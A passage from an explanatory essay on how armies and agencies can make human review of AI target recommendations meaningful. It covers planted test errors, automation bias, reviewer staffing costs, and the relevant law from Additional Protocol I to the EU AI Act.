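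Planted errors may also improve vigilance, because people find common things more easily than rare ones. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. But planting enough errors to raise the rate that much would waste a lot of reviewers' time. If one recommendation in ten were a planted error, reviewers would spend a tenth of their hours on fictitious cases.

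A small number of planted errors is enough to roughly measure how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 36 to 81 per cent. Some of the errors should be false entries in records that look normal, because reviewers who catch only what a photograph reveals would have missed the error that led to the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade. The software must also remove every planted case before anyone can act on it.

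### Making it easy to say no

Rejecting advice often takes more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction required extra effort. Headquarters could reduce this problem with almost no added work by requiring the same two lines of reasons for an approval as for a rejection.

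A reviewer also needs a way to answer "cannot tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid participants for accuracy, they sought the advice less and answered more accurately. They also suspended judgement somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

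Incentives may partly explain why evidence of automation bias is stronger in laboratories than in workplaces. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker evidence of bias or none. But if a commander counts the targets officers approve and not the ones they rightly reject, officers have an incentive to approve, and a formal right to refuse will probably achieve little.

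### What does a proper review cost?

The cost in staff depends almost entirely on the time per case.

| Time per recommendation | Hours for 1,000 recommendations | Analysts needed to finish in one 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 417 |

Hehir, who campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons, notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war. She doubts that people can fully verify targets at that pace. If each check took 30 minutes, verifying 4,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, which would require 42 analysts working twelve-hour shifts for four days.

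A team of 42 reviewers is large by recent standards but much smaller than older targeting cells. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. An army could add 42 reviewers and still keep nearly all of that reduction in staff. Finding enough people with the right skills and security clearance may be harder than paying them.

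A minimum review time would stop the fastest approvals. It has some experimental support, since pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) relied on AI more when they worked under a time limit. But an officer can wait for a timer to run out without checking anything. It would be better to require evidence of the review, such as the date of the newest image the officer opened and the result of a map search.

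### Checking more where the harm is permanent

A death from a mistaken strike can't be undone, whereas a welfare agency can refund a false debt, though late and without undoing everything the demand caused. It therefore makes sense to spend more time on decisions about strikes than on most other decisions, and more on some strikes than on others.

If a headquarters gives 200 of 1,000 targets a 30-minute review and the other 800 three minutes each, the reviews take 140 hours, instead of the 500 needed to give every target 30 minutes. Sweden's MASAI trial tested a similar approach in breast screening, with more than 100,000 women. Software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read the highest-risk images and one read the rest. According to results published in 2025, this took 44 per cent fewer readings than having two radiologists read every image, and found 6.4 cancers per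 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

The method works only if the most dangerous errors end up in the group that gets the longer review. If headquarters had chosen that group by looking for schools and hospitals in its own database, the Minab school would have received three minutes, because the database listed it as a naval facility. It would be better to choose targets by how old their records are, or by whether a public map shows a school or clinic at the site.

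Military planners object that delay kills people too. A missile launcher may fire while an analyst waits for a new image, and a slower campaign may last longer. Suppose a half-day review of 1,000 targets removes 40 wrong ones, and striking each of those would have killed five civilians. The review then saves 200 civilians and is worth the delay unless the delay leads to more than 200 deaths. Planners may reasonably disagree about how many deaths the delay would cause, and about how to weigh the lives of their own soldiers against those of foreign civilians.

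The objection is strong for a launcher about to fire but much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. Staff can check fixed sites before a war begins, when a day's delay does little harm. When people have only a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did, the useful safeguards are those put in place beforehand, such as narrower classification criteria and working radios.

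### What the rules require

The main legal duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which does not mention AI. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The article therefore sets no minimum review time or number of sources, but an officer would find it hard to justify skipping a check that was easy and available.

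More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The ICRC considers the duty to verify targets to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, and the UN mission on Iran applied that duty to the United States. Not every state accepts that reasoning for every rule. At the talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Türkiye stressed that it is not a party to the protocol, according to an automatic UN transcript. It said that accepting the word "must" in the new text did not mean it recognised settled customary law.

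US policy leaves much to commanders' judgement. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons, not software that proposes targets to a person, and it does not specify how long or with what evidence anyone must review a recommendation. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, also revised in 2023, tells planners to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasises speed and argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended.

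The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative, covers decision-support systems. Kahn and colleagues write that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and the trials give little reason to expect training alone to be enough.

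#### The UN text on autonomous weapons

A group of government experts finished a text on autonomous weapons in Geneva on September 5, 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes. The ICRC (2026) had supported those requirements in August and linked them to the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

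An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, told states to address bias in data sets and to mitigate automation bias as much as possible. Human Rights Watch does not list either point among the deletions. The draft described such measures as additional to states' legal obligations. *Box IV* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for removing that phrase so that the measures could become binding.

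In November, a review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a Brazilian ambassador as complaining that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law still applies.

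Even a binding treaty might not cover most of the failures at Minab. The chair of the talks explained in September that whether the text applies to a system depends on what the system can do, in this case select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that only recommends targets would probably fall outside it.

#### The EU's AI Act

The most detailed duty is a civilian one in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers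 can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The act also excludes systems that armies use exclusively for military purposes, so an EU country could have looser rules for software that proposes bombing targets than for software that checks housing benefit.

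### Can a duty of human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. In his view, the requirement makes a faulty system look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. It also lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for a system they barely control.

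Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

One argument for human oversight is that people do catch some errors. The physicians in Chanda's study resisted most of the wrong advice that contradicted them, and police in West Fargo reportedly declined to act on the face match with Angela Lipps. Removing the reviewer would lose those corrections and leave nobody to make the legal judgements that an attack requires.

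Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show with evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval before they adopt the system. He does not propose removing the reviewer. His proposal answers much of the reply, because the evidence would show whether a reviewer catches 65 per cent of errors, which is valuable, or only 5 per cent, which makes the review mostly a formality.

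Armies could meet the demand for evidence fairly easily. Before using a system in combat, they could plant errors of each kind, including false records, and measure how many their reviewers catch when working at the speed expected in war. Public approval is harder, because publishing the results would reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. A legislative committee with security clearance could instead examine the results in private, with the power to withhold funding if reviewers caught too few errors.
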